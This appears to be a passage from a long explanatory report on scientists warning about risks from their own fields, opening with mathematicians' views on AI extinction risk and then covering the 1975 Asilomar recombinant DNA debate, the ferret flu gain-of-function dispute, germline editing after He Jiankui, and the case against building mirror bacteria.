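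The other report is *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a LessWrong post by a working academic mathematician. In 2025, colleagues stared incredulously when the author tried to explain the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2026 they still stared, but they also asked what they should do. About 20 people the author knows personally now put the probability of doom above 5 percent. But the author says top mathematicians are leaving for OpenAI without having considered existential risk "for five minutes".

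This is one person's testimony, drawn almost entirely from private conversations. The 20 were friends, colleagues or students of the person who persuaded them, and the author admits that the conversations sometimes required forcefulness and may have worked only because of existing trust. The author does not report how many people heard the argument and rejected it, so readers can't calculate a success rate. Still, it is useful evidence that many mathematicians had never seriously looked at the extinction argument.

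The journalist's sample was broader, but the published interviews are mostly about the future of mathematics and took place before the Navier–Stokes announcement. People who were optimistic about their research in July may have had no opinion on extinction. The LessWrong author does agree with the journalist that mathematicians' sense of doom is mostly about losing their jobs.

There may be too few places for those who do want to work on safety. A mathematician leaving a postdoctoral position for the field replied to the post that Resolution, a safety organization, had stopped taking applications for its learning theory team because it had received too many.

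## Recombinant DNA in the 1970s: biologists call a pause and then divide

In the early 1970s a group of molecular biologists became worried about their own experiments and paused some of them, whereas the mathematicians and economists of 2026 were worried about machines that other people were building. The most famous of the biologists then quarreled over how real the danger was, how strict the rules should be and who should write them.

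### The experiment that raised the alarm

Paul Berg wanted to know whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. He chose simian virus 40 (SV40), which infects monkeys, causes tumors in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like cancer cells. Many people had already received SV40 by accident, because manufacturers grew the first polio vaccine in monkey kidney cells and some batches contained the virus. Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981, notes that the available information on several million recipients suggested no change in cancer rates.

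Another part of the plan, which Yi (2025) reconstructs in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, caused the trouble. A colleague of Berg's would join SV40's DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies along with its own. The graduate student Janet Mertz would then put the combined ring into *E. coli*, a bacterium that multiplies quickly, to make many copies of the virus's genes. She hoped to return altered copies to animal cells and learn how the genes cause tumors.

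But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, which is why Robert Pollack telephoned Berg in 1971. A laboratory worker might swallow some of the bacteria, which might survive or pass the plasmid to bacteria already in the gut. Bacteria carrying the plasmid might then make the virus's proteins inside the worker and spread to other people. A disaster required all of these steps, and nobody knew how likely any of them was. Most biologists thought that K-12, the strain they used, had become too weak after decades in the laboratory to survive outside it. Pollack still called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

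Berg put off the bacterial experiment that fall, but he could stop only his own laboratory. In 1972 Herbert Boyer's group in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends. Mertz found that pieces cut this way join to one another, which made combining DNA much easier. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford soon joined two plasmids, each making bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic, and put the result into *E. coli*.

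### Two votes and two letters

Boyer described this work at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, in New Hampshire, on 11–15 June 1973. Peterson (2010) recounts in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that somebody remarked that they could now put together any DNA they wanted. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for time to discuss the dangers. The chairs gave them half an hour on the last morning, when many of the 130 participants had left.

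Those who remained voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and then, by a slim majority, to publicize the letter. Singer and Söll polled all the participants by mail and again found strong support for sending the letter but only a slim majority for publishing it in *Science*. Biologists were therefore already divided over whether to tell the public about the danger when no one had yet worked out what it was.

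In the letter, Singer and Söll (1973) wrote that some of the new molecules were "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public". They asked for a study committee, and the academy invited Berg to form it. He met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. Time's *Doomsday* quotes him as "really shocked" that other scientists were planning the tumor-virus experiment he had given up. David Baltimore and Richard Roblin were ready to urge a moratorium on a wide range of experiments, while others thought that even suggesting one infringed on scientists' right to design their own research. They settled on three groups of experiments:

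- **Making bacteria more dangerous.** Scientists should put off building plasmids that would give bacteria toxins or resistance to antibiotics that they did not already have.
- **Using animal viruses.** Scientists should also put off joining DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.
- **Using other animal DNA.** Scientists should weigh these experiments carefully, because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumor viruses.

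Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) published these requests in July as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They also asked NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

Some of the eleven signatures resulted from bargaining. Cohen had asked to join the committee, and Berg had turned him down. When Cohen learned that no plasmid specialist had been at the MIT meeting, he feared for his own field and threatened to write a rival letter. Berg then invited him to sign, and later invited Boyer and two more Stanford scientists.

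Many scientists protested but observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. A company that sold the cutting enzymes enclosed a notice telling customers not to use them for the experiments described in the letter. In Britain, where two people had died the year before after smallpox escaped from a London laboratory, the Medical Research Council in effect banned the experiments. The halt had almost no precedent, and the closest was an agreement among physicists early in the Second World War not to publish research that might help Germany build an atomic bomb.

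### Asilomar and the graded rules

On 24 February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California. Peterson counted 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Baltimore said in his opening remarks that they would discuss the hazards of the research, but not whether anyone should do it at all or how to keep it out of biological warfare.

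Most of the participants knew a great deal about DNA but little about germs. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted to having too little experience. Anderson later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". He had a point, because the warning was about infection, and many of the most eminent people in the room were close to being outsiders on that subject.

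The panel on plasmids proposed six classes of experiment and wanted a ban on the most dangerous class. Some participants were afraid to call any experiment hazardous, in case the temporary halt became permanent. By Berg's account, the debate changed when somebody suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to it, so that people no longer had to choose between a ban and complete freedom. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, added biological containment, in which scientists would breed bacteria and plasmids too weak to live outside the laboratory. The conference settled on four levels of containment.

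| Level | Typical experiment | Main precautions, added to those above |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not ordinarily exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that releases droplets |
| Moderate | Using DNA from primates, or purified segments of viruses that do not cause cancer | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria and plasmids |
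| High | Some work with highly dangerous germs | Airlocks, showers, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weak strains |

Participants also named some experiments that nobody should do yet, including large-scale work (ten or more liters of culture) on DNA that might make harmful products.

Combining physical barriers with weakened bacteria is powerful because the two effects multiply. Suppose that ten liters of culture hold 10¹² bacteria, that one in a million escapes, and that only one in 100 million of those can survive outside. The expected number of survivors is

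10¹² × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 0.01,

or about one for every hundred batches. This assumes that the two barriers fail independently. A weak strain that regained its strength by picking up DNA from a healthy one would break that assumption.

On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their experiments. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organizers worked through the night on a statement, and close to noon the next day Berg asked for a show of hands. Four or five people voted against it, including Joshua Lederberg, James Watson and Cohen. Anderson voted in favor because he had not had time to consider all the issues, so people probably agreed less than the near-unanimous vote suggests.

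NIH adopted the statement as interim rules for the laboratories it funded. That summer its advisory committee drafted permanent guidelines that many scientists thought too lax. Berg objected, as did 48 biologists in a joint letter, and the committee tightened the draft in December. NIH issued the final guidelines in June 1976.

### Why the leading biologists disagreed

Lederberg, who won a Nobel Prize in 1958 for work on how bacteria exchange genes, expressed grave concern at Asilomar about the plasmid panel's recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". The panel members were guessing about dangers that nobody had measured, and a legislature that writes a guess into law may take years to remove it. NIH partly met this objection by issuing guidelines rather than formal regulations, because officials could revise guidelines as evidence came in. But Lederberg was right that the participants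 had little basis for ranking experiments by risk.

Cohen reasonably protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. He later argued that recombinant molecules were not really new. In 1977 he and a colleague reported that bacteria containing Boyer's enzyme can join pieces of DNA by themselves. This showed that such combinations could occur inside living cells, though not that they were common in nature. Cohen also had an interest in the outcome, because Stanford had filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the halt. Stanford argued that a patent would help it control how people used the technology.

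Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, changed his position most publicly. At a meeting on tumor viruses in 1973, a colleague suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable if the work helped control cancer. Watson said he could not accept them so easily, since they might include people who had nothing to do with the work. The next year he signed the letter asking for a halt. At Asilomar he called for lifting the halt without the restrictions the plasmid panel wanted, and Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months. Anderson and another British scientist had presented some new evidence that K-12 was fairly safe, but Watson's complaint was about the restrictions. He later called signing a mistake and became one of the loudest opponents of the rules, so his signature is good evidence of his views only for the summer of 1974.

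Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired the biology division at the California Institute of Technology, thought the rules did not go far enough. He argued that bacteria and higher organisms had evolved separately for a very long time, and that crossing the barrier between them might affect evolution in ways that physical containment could not prevent. He wanted to confine the work to a few laboratories with the strictest containment. Much depended on whether bacteria and higher organisms already exchange genes in nature, which nobody yet knew. If they do, the laboratory combinations are similar to ones that have already occurred naturally.

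George Wald of Harvard, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on vision, gave a related reason. Evolution usually changes proteins slowly, giving a species and its surroundings time to adjust, but biologists could now move whole genes overnight. Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard Medical School, replied that a new combination of genes also has to compete, and that a bacterium that spends energy on a protein it doesn't need will usually lose to one that doesn't. This is a strong answer to the fear of a superior new germ, but it is less reassuring about a worker who swallows a large dose.

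Erwin Chargaff, who had warned that nobody can recall a new form of life, also doubted that a few curious scientists had any moral right to alter what evolution had produced. He thought *E. coli* was an absurd choice of host because it lives inside people. He later compared the biologists at Asilomar to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade. Experiments showing that K-12 was harmless could not settle whether the right people had judged its safety.

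Berg stood between these camps. He wanted the research to go ahead soon, but under rules strict enough to make his own work slower and more expensive. Freeman Dyson addressed his argument about the harm of delay to Berg, although Berg had asked for much less restriction than Chargaff or Wald.

### Laureates on both sides in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard planned a moderate-containment laboratory in an old biology building in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Wald and his wife, the biologist Ruth Hubbard, opposed it. They thought a crowded city was the wrong place for such work, and critics pointed out that ants infested the building. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, sided with them. Baltimore, who taught at MIT and had won a Nobel Prize the year before, defended the research. Wald was also a laureate, so the city's councillors could not settle the question by deferring to a Nobel Prize winner.

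The council voted for a moratorium in July, and the city set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, with seven non-specialist residents from different neighborhoods, a doctor and the commissioner of health and hospitals. After months of testimony, the residents concluded that the work could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additional safeguards. In 1977 the city passed an ordinance that required extra containment and health monitoring. Other cities passed similar ordinances, which mostly added to the guidelines.

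Wald had not stopped the research, but ordinary people had not panicked as some scientists had feared. The episode is good evidence that non-specialists can reach a sensible decision when experts disagree, provided they have time to question them. The professors went on arguing. Deric reports in *Forum on DNA Research Starts Today* that four Harvard professors, including Hubbard and Davis, were due to speak on opposing sides at a National Academy of Sciences forum in Washington in March 1977.

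### The evidence that relaxed the rules

Several kinds of evidence reduced the fear. Two British studies published in 1975 followed K-12 after volunteers swallowed it and supported the view that the strain was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that scientists were very unlikely to turn K-12 into a dangerous germ by accident. That year biologists also discovered that animal genes often contain interruptions, which animal cells can edit out but bacteria cannot, so a bacterium with a whole animal gene will often fail to make the gene's protein. Scientists had also bred the weakened strains that Brenner had proposed.

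NIH researchers then tested a scenario close to the one first feared. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, into *E. coli* and gave the live bacteria to mice. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected.

In December 1977, an NIH meeting on relaxing the guidelines drew "an overflow crowd", Carlson and Goldhaber (1977) reported in *Recombinant DNA*. NIH began to relax the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978 and moved many experiments to lower containment levels. According to Peterson, research had resumed without any material escaping from laboratories.

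This good record does not show that the halt prevented a disaster. The polyoma result is also limited, since it concerned one virus, one host and one animal. The historian Susan Wright argued more broadly in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the experts had mainly asked whether K-12 could start an epidemic, and that scientists and officials then treated the reassuring answer as if it covered recombinant DNA in general. This is a fair criticism of how people used the Falmouth findings, but the findings still answered the fear that had started the controversy.

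### Two readings of Asilomar

Many scientists remember Asilomar as proof that researchers can heed a warning about their own work, and biologists who called for later halts have often cited it. The record partly supports this view. The biologists stopped before anyone had been hurt, made sacrifices to do so, and loosened the rules only as evidence came in. The pause also held even though rivals might have used it to get ahead.

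Critics think the participants defined the question narrowly and kept control of it. In *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky objected to how the organizers chose the participants, limited the subjects, made decisions and handled dissent. He suggested that they could have invited more specialists in infectious disease, as well as environmental and workers' health groups. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, argued in 2015 that people have learned from the memory of Asilomar to expect scientists to decide which dangers deserve attention and the public to react afterward.

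Solid evidence supports this reading too. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter calling for public participation, but the participants never formally discussed it. The organizers had invited Jonathan Beckwith, who signed the letter, but when he could not come, they refused to take a younger member in his place. Berg later wrote that scientists had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", a remark quoted in *Trust in Science*, a paper about the proposed ban on editing human embryos. The broader questions were not new to them. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes an evening in Sicily in 1971 when Berg and about 80 others discussed the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering until midnight.

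Krimsky conceded that a more open meeting might have lost control of the issues, and the narrow agenda probably made agreement possible. The participants could barely rank experiments by risk in three and a half days, and they would not have settled the ethics of altering human genes as well. But the organizers also treated the public as a threat to good rules, and Cambridge suggests that this was a mistake, although it was only one city and an unusually well-educated one. National legislation would have been a second test, but none of the bills on recombinant DNA in Congress passed, partly because scientists lobbied against them.

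The commercial history also counts against the flattering version. Yi writes that the race to clone insulin included a breach of the guidelines at the University of California, San Francisco, and gives little evidence that regulation was effective. Scientists followed a short, voluntary halt among colleagues better than lasting rules in a race for products. On the fiftieth anniversary, the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) went further and argued that money and politics had mattered more than the scientists' meeting. That seems too strong for 1974 and 1975, when the biologists acted before any government told them to, but more plausible for later years.

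Several hundred people met at the same conference center in February 2025 for a meeting called The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. The organizers included biological weapons, which Baltimore had set aside in 1975, and invited ethicists, historians and social scientists along with biologists, thereby accepting much of the critics' case. Participants wrote several separate appeals instead of voting on one set of rules. A wide agenda is harder to turn into rules, whereas in 1975 Berg had a single question, a noon deadline and a government agency ready to adopt the answer.

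*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) pairs Asilomar, which individual scientists organized, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments organized and which came into effect a month later. The pairing is useful because the biologists' voluntary halt could restrain only colleagues who wanted to avoid accidents, not somebody who wanted to cause harm.

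## Engineered viruses, edited embryos and mirror life

Biologists have argued over three more warnings about their own work since Asilomar. Flu researchers paused their most alarming experiments in 2012 and resumed them a year later. Geneticists agreed that nobody should yet make a baby from an edited embryo. One man did it anyway, and the rest then argued over whether to call for a moratorium. By contrast, several of the people who had hoped to build mirror life decided that nobody should.

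### Flu that spreads between ferrets

By 2011 two laboratories had made bird flu viruses that pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus, H5N1, had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread from one person to another. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam engineered three mutations into it and then passed it from ferret to ferret ten times, after which it spread through the air to animals in neighboring cages. Every virus that spread this way had the same five changes to its proteins. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison put a mutated H5N1 surface protein onto the virus behind the 2009 pandemic. Both experiments were gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new abilities. Both men argued that health officials could now watch for the same mutations in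 wild viruses.

In December 2011 an advisory board to the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that somebody could use to repeat the experiments. The next month Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause. They wrote that they needed time to explain the work's benefits and that governments needed time to set policy, but they did not concede that the work was too dangerous. The board relented in March after seeing revised papers, both papers were out by June, and the researchers ended the pause in January 2013. They had finished the disputed experiments before the pause began, so it delayed only their later work.

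The argument resumed in the summer of 2014, after the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention admitted that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. In July the Cambridge Working Group, formed by scientists who had met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked laboratories to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic germs until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch was a leading member, and the Stanford microbiologist David Relman and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby also signed. Fouchier and Kawaoka joined a rival group, Scientists for Science, whose members were confident that laboratories could do such work safely and thought it essential for understanding disease. Both groups proposed a meeting of scientists to settle the matter, and the Cambridge group cited Asilomar as its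 model.

Lipsitch and Inglesby put numbers on the danger in the journal *mBio*:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = P(a worker is infected) × P(the infection starts a pandemic) × deaths in the pandemic.

American high-containment laboratories had reported four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent a year. The two authors estimated a 5 to 60 percent chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic, so each laboratory's yearly chance of causing one was roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent. They put the death toll between 2 million and 1.4 billion. At the higher probability, each laboratory-year would lead to between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average.

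Fouchier replied that his laboratory was far safer than the average one, because its staff wore respirators, had flu vaccinations and could take antiviral drugs at once. He multiplied the small chances that each safeguard would fail and concluded that an accident would lead to spread less than once in 33 billion years. Even the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's probabilities implies one pandemic in 10,000 years, which is at least three million times as often.

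Fouchier was right that an average over many laboratories may not describe his. But no laboratory has a record long enough to support a claim about billions of years. As with the two barriers at Asilomar, his figure also holds only if the safeguards fail independently, and in real accidents they often fail together. A worker who does not know that a sample contains the dangerous virus will not put on the respirator or ask for the drugs. A milder form of this had just happened, when government scientists sent out a flu sample that was thought to be harmless but contained H5N1.

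Neither side persuaded the other, and the US government has since changed its policy several times. In October 2014 it paused new funding for gain-of-function work on flu and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It commissioned a risk assessment of about a thousand pages, and in December 2017 it lifted the pause and had a panel review such proposals individually. By early 2019 the panel had approved new projects by both Fouchier and Kawaoka. After covid-19 emerged, a bitter dispute began over whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory.

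In July 2026 the US government announced its strictest policy so far, replacing the frameworks of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research*. The policy ends federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, defined by seven outcomes such as making an agent spread more easily or defeat a vaccine. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping DGOF research*, a commentary for a group that campaigns against such work, welcomed it as a ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Infection Control Today (2026) reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November and that several experts feared it would also stop carefully regulated research that protects the public. The training organization CITI Program notes that the ban covers only federal money, and that Congress would have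 to act to stop privately funded work. Every restriction since the flu researchers' voluntary one-year pause has come from officials.

### Edited embryos

Germline editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change. It became practical after 2012, when Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and others turned a bacterial defense system, CRISPR, into a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In January 2015 Doudna held a small meeting in California's Napa Valley, and that March she and 17 others, including the Asilomar organizers Paul Berg and David Baltimore, strongly discouraged attempts to make edited babies for the time being. A week earlier the biotechnology executive Edward Lanphier and four colleagues had called for a voluntary moratorium that would also cover laboratory work on human reproductive cells. In December an international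 summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead with edited babies until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The children did not need this, because clinics can already keep a father's HIV from reaching a child, and his edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people. Several American scientists had known of his plans and some had advised against them, but none made them public. He knew of the appeals for restraint. His application for ethical approval cited a 2017 report by the US National Academies, which had allowed that trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

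In March 2019 Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Charpentier, Berg and 14 others called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical uses of human germline editing, which changes heritable DNA. They proposed a fixed period, perhaps five years, in which no country would allow such uses. After that, a country could allow them if it gave notice, weighed the case publicly and had broad agreement among its people.

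Doudna did not sign the proposal, which she thought largely repeated what scientists had been saying since 2015. She preferred binding regulation, and later that year she wrote in *Science* that moratoria were "no longer strong enough countermeasures". Baltimore, who had chaired the summit at which He defended his work, did not sign either. Doudna's argument has good support, since He had ignored several appeals and only a court stopped him. But Lander's group was also appealing to governments, so the two camps differed less over what should happen than over what to call it and who could lift it. Rivalry may have played some part, because Lander's institute was fighting Doudna's university over CRISPR patents. It cannot be the whole explanation, since Charpentier shared the invention with Doudna and signed.

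An unsafe embryo edit would harm children and perhaps their descendants, but it would spread only as fast as people have children, and doctors could find the carriers. This would be a serious wrong but far from an existential risk. The moratorium's supporters were mostly worried about safety, consent and inequality.

### How a mirror bacterium would escape control

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build DNA from right-handed parts and proteins from left-handed ones. Mirror life would use the opposite form of every such molecule. Existing life cannot evolve into mirror life, because evolution works in small steps and would have to flip every kind of molecule at once, so a mirror organism will exist only if somebody makes one.

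Chemists have already made large mirror proteins, and Ting Zhu, now at Westlake University in China, reported in 2016 that a mirror enzyme could copy mirror DNA. Other biologists are learning to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. Jack Szostak, who won a Nobel Prize in 2009 for work on chromosomes and now studies how life began, told Marshall (2025), in *The story of mirror life*, that the two lines of research will eventually combine and allow somebody to build a mirror cell, by which he meant a bacterium. A mirror virus would be harmless because it can multiply only in mirror cells, and mirror plants and animals are far harder to make.

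A mirror bacterium grown alone on suitable food would be as healthy as the strain it copied. The danger comes from other organisms' failure to recognize it. Bacteria constantly leak into human tissue through small wounds and the walls of the gut, and the immune system normally clears them. *Microbial Primer*, a 2026 introduction to the subject, explains why it might not clear mirror bacteria. Immune cells detect bacteria with receptors that fit particular molecules on them, and virtually all of those molecules have a handedness. The proteins that immune cells use to follow, swallow and digest bacteria also depend on handedness. A few defenses, including some antimicrobial peptides, do not, but it is unclear what would activate them if the bacteria had gone undetected.

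Antibodies can bind molecules of almost any shape. But to make the best ones, the body has to cut up an invader's proteins and show the pieces to other immune cells, and its enzymes do not cut mirror proteins properly.

Viruses that kill bacteria in soil and water would be useless against mirror bacteria, because they reproduce using their host's machinery. Szostak said in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that he was "absolutely 100 percent sure" of this. Many microscopic predators and natural antibiotics would probably fail too, but that is less certain.

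Food is the obvious weakness, since most nutrients have the wrong handedness. Some have none, such as the amino acid glycine, and ordinary *E. coli* can grow on nutrients of this kind alone. The growth of any bacterial population depends on the balance between dividing and dying:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^((g − k)·t),

where N₀ is the starting number, g is how many times a day the bacteria double and k is how many times a day deaths halve them. A natural germ that doubles ten times a day and loses as many cells as it makes stays at the same number. Suppose that a badly fed mirror bacterium doubles only once a day and almost nothing kills it. One cell would become 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, in 40 days, which is roughly a gram of bacteria. Poor growth is therefore no protection if k is small enough, and most of the dispute is over how small k would be.

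### Five years of private checking

In earlier decades a few people pointed out that mirror organisms might be immune to attack, but hardly anyone followed this up. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recalls that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis presented mirror life in their book *Regenesis* as a safely separate biology. They reasoned that if it could not interact with natural organisms, it could not harm them. That lack of interaction now looks like the danger, because bacteria are kept in check mostly by their interactions with other organisms.

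In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, including mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes (2026), in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Glass also recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was present, much the same gap that Ephraim Anderson had complained of at Asilomar. The foundation then made two awards totaling nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

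Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, had been collecting information on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and a staff member suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 it began funding research by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had earlier warned about his own invention, a way of spreading engineered genes through wild populations. Esvelt grew more worried as he read, and in February 2022 he took the problem to Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. According to Ornes, Relman then consulted ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists in the same hope, but none of them could find a flaw in Esvelt's reasoning.

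Relman and Szostak gathered a group that spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to refute the claim that mirror cells would be an existential threat. Szostak had first assumed that a mirror bacterium would lack the highly evolved mechanisms needed to cause disease, but he concluded that a bacterium that nothing kills does not need them. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, had expected antibodies to provide protection, but he changed his mind when he considered how the immune system must detect an invader before it makes them.

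For others, the change meant seeing danger in work they had pursued or hoped to pursue. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had shared the first National Science Foundation grant for work on mirror life. Glass told Ornes that he "started feeling ill" when he realized that his two decades of research on synthetic cells could help to cause a catastrophe. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, names Adamala and the biochemist Michael Kay as authors who had hoped to help build mirror life. Church was also an author.

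The group briefed officials in several countries, then published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) in *Science* in December 2024, along with a 299-page technical report. The paper has 38 authors, including two Nobel laureates, Szostak and Gregory Winter, a chemistry laureate known for antibody drugs. They wrote that most of them had started out skeptical, but that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Unless compelling evidence of safety appears, they want nobody to build or fund a mirror organism. They also want to prevent anyone from making a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, while work on individual mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells continues.

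This history is better evidence than the 38 signatures alone, since the authors included people with good reason to look for a mistake. But people who heard the argument in private and were not convinced had no reason to become authors, and nobody has published a count of them.

### What the doubters say

Some doubters think the subject is premature. Markus Schmidt of the Austrian company Biofaction told Marshall that nobody has come close to making even an ordinary cell from scratch. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, ranked the danger to humanity at "about position 382 on my list", though he wants the discussion to continue. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London replied to this kind of objection that warnings are most useful early, before people have tied their careers and a lot of money to a technique. Her argument is stronger when it comes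 to planning, though the danger is distant enough that scientists have time to test the claims first.

Ellington also says in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. In other words, he expects g in the growth equation to be very low. This is plausible for the first mirror bacterium, which Szostak agrees would probably be crippled. But a team able to build one could also improve it, for example by adding genes that let it eat ordinary glucose.

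The immunological objection is more specific. Anthrax bacteria have a capsule made of an amino acid with the "wrong" handedness, and *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* describes a vaccine that used the capsule's material to raise antibodies, which helped immune cells swallow the bacteria. So the body has some defense, but it makes these antibodies without cutting up proteins, and the article concludes that relying on them alone would not be ideal. Researchers can keep testing the immune response with mirror molecules, without making anything that reproduces. They can't test the ecological claims that way, and the warning of a threat to much of life, rather than just a dangerous infection, depends on those claims.

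Schmidt suggested designing a mirror bacterium to need a nutrient that does not exist in nature or to self-destruct after a set time. Combining several such controls would make escape very unlikely. Adamala and colleagues accept that these controls lower the risk of an accident, but point out that somebody else could remove them fairly easily once a working mirror bacterium existed. Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University thinks malicious use is less likely than it sounds, because even governments with ample resources have struggled to make biological weapons that cause mass casualties.

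### Decisions by late 2026

The article had promised public discussion, and a series of meetings followed. In February 2025, at the Asilomar anniversary meeting, 96 biotechnology experts signed a statement agreeing with its conclusions, and participants at a conference in Paris later that year largely agreed too. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, an account of symposia in Japan, shows that some people still argue for the benefits. Speakers there discussed the risks, but also new drugs and materials and their estimated economic value.

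Official bodies have mostly sided with the warning:

- **Britain.** A science advice note, *Mirror life* (2025), summarizes an expert roundtable that wanted to keep self-replicating organisms apart from useful mirror molecules in any regulation. It is not government policy.
- **UNESCO.** Its International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms.
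- **World Health Organization.** WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) concludes that mirror life would bring few benefits and could plausibly cause catastrophic harm.
- **United Nations.** The brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, *Mirror Life*, which came out in March 2026, calls for a global forum to define red lines.
- **United States.** ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), the July policy that also covers flu experiments, counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money cannot pay for it.

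Private funders such as the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation have also said they will not fund work to create mirror life. There is no binding global ban on it. Scientists from the National University of Singapore, who hosted a meeting on the subject in late September 2026, wrote in The Straits Times (*Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*) that scientists still disagree over how early in the research the limit should be set.

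The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, which would make mirror proteins. Adamala regards it as the natural place to stop, because she thinks going from there to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to build one because it could make useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry does, and he thinks a ribosome is still far from being a living thing.

### Why the builders were persuaded

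The three cases allow a rough test of why the mirror-life warning worked on the people whose research it limits.

| Possible reason | Ferret flu | Edited embryos | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific mechanism | Yes, shown in live animals | Yes, for harm to the child | Yes, but untested as a whole |
| Authors from the field | Few of the critics | Yes, though divided over a moratorium | Yes, after others had convinced them |
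| An analysis that others could check | Yes, with estimates millions of times apart | Partly, since much of the dispute was about values | Yes, 299 pages |
| Little to give up | No, a working research program | Yes, for most researchers | Yes, except for mirror ribosomes |

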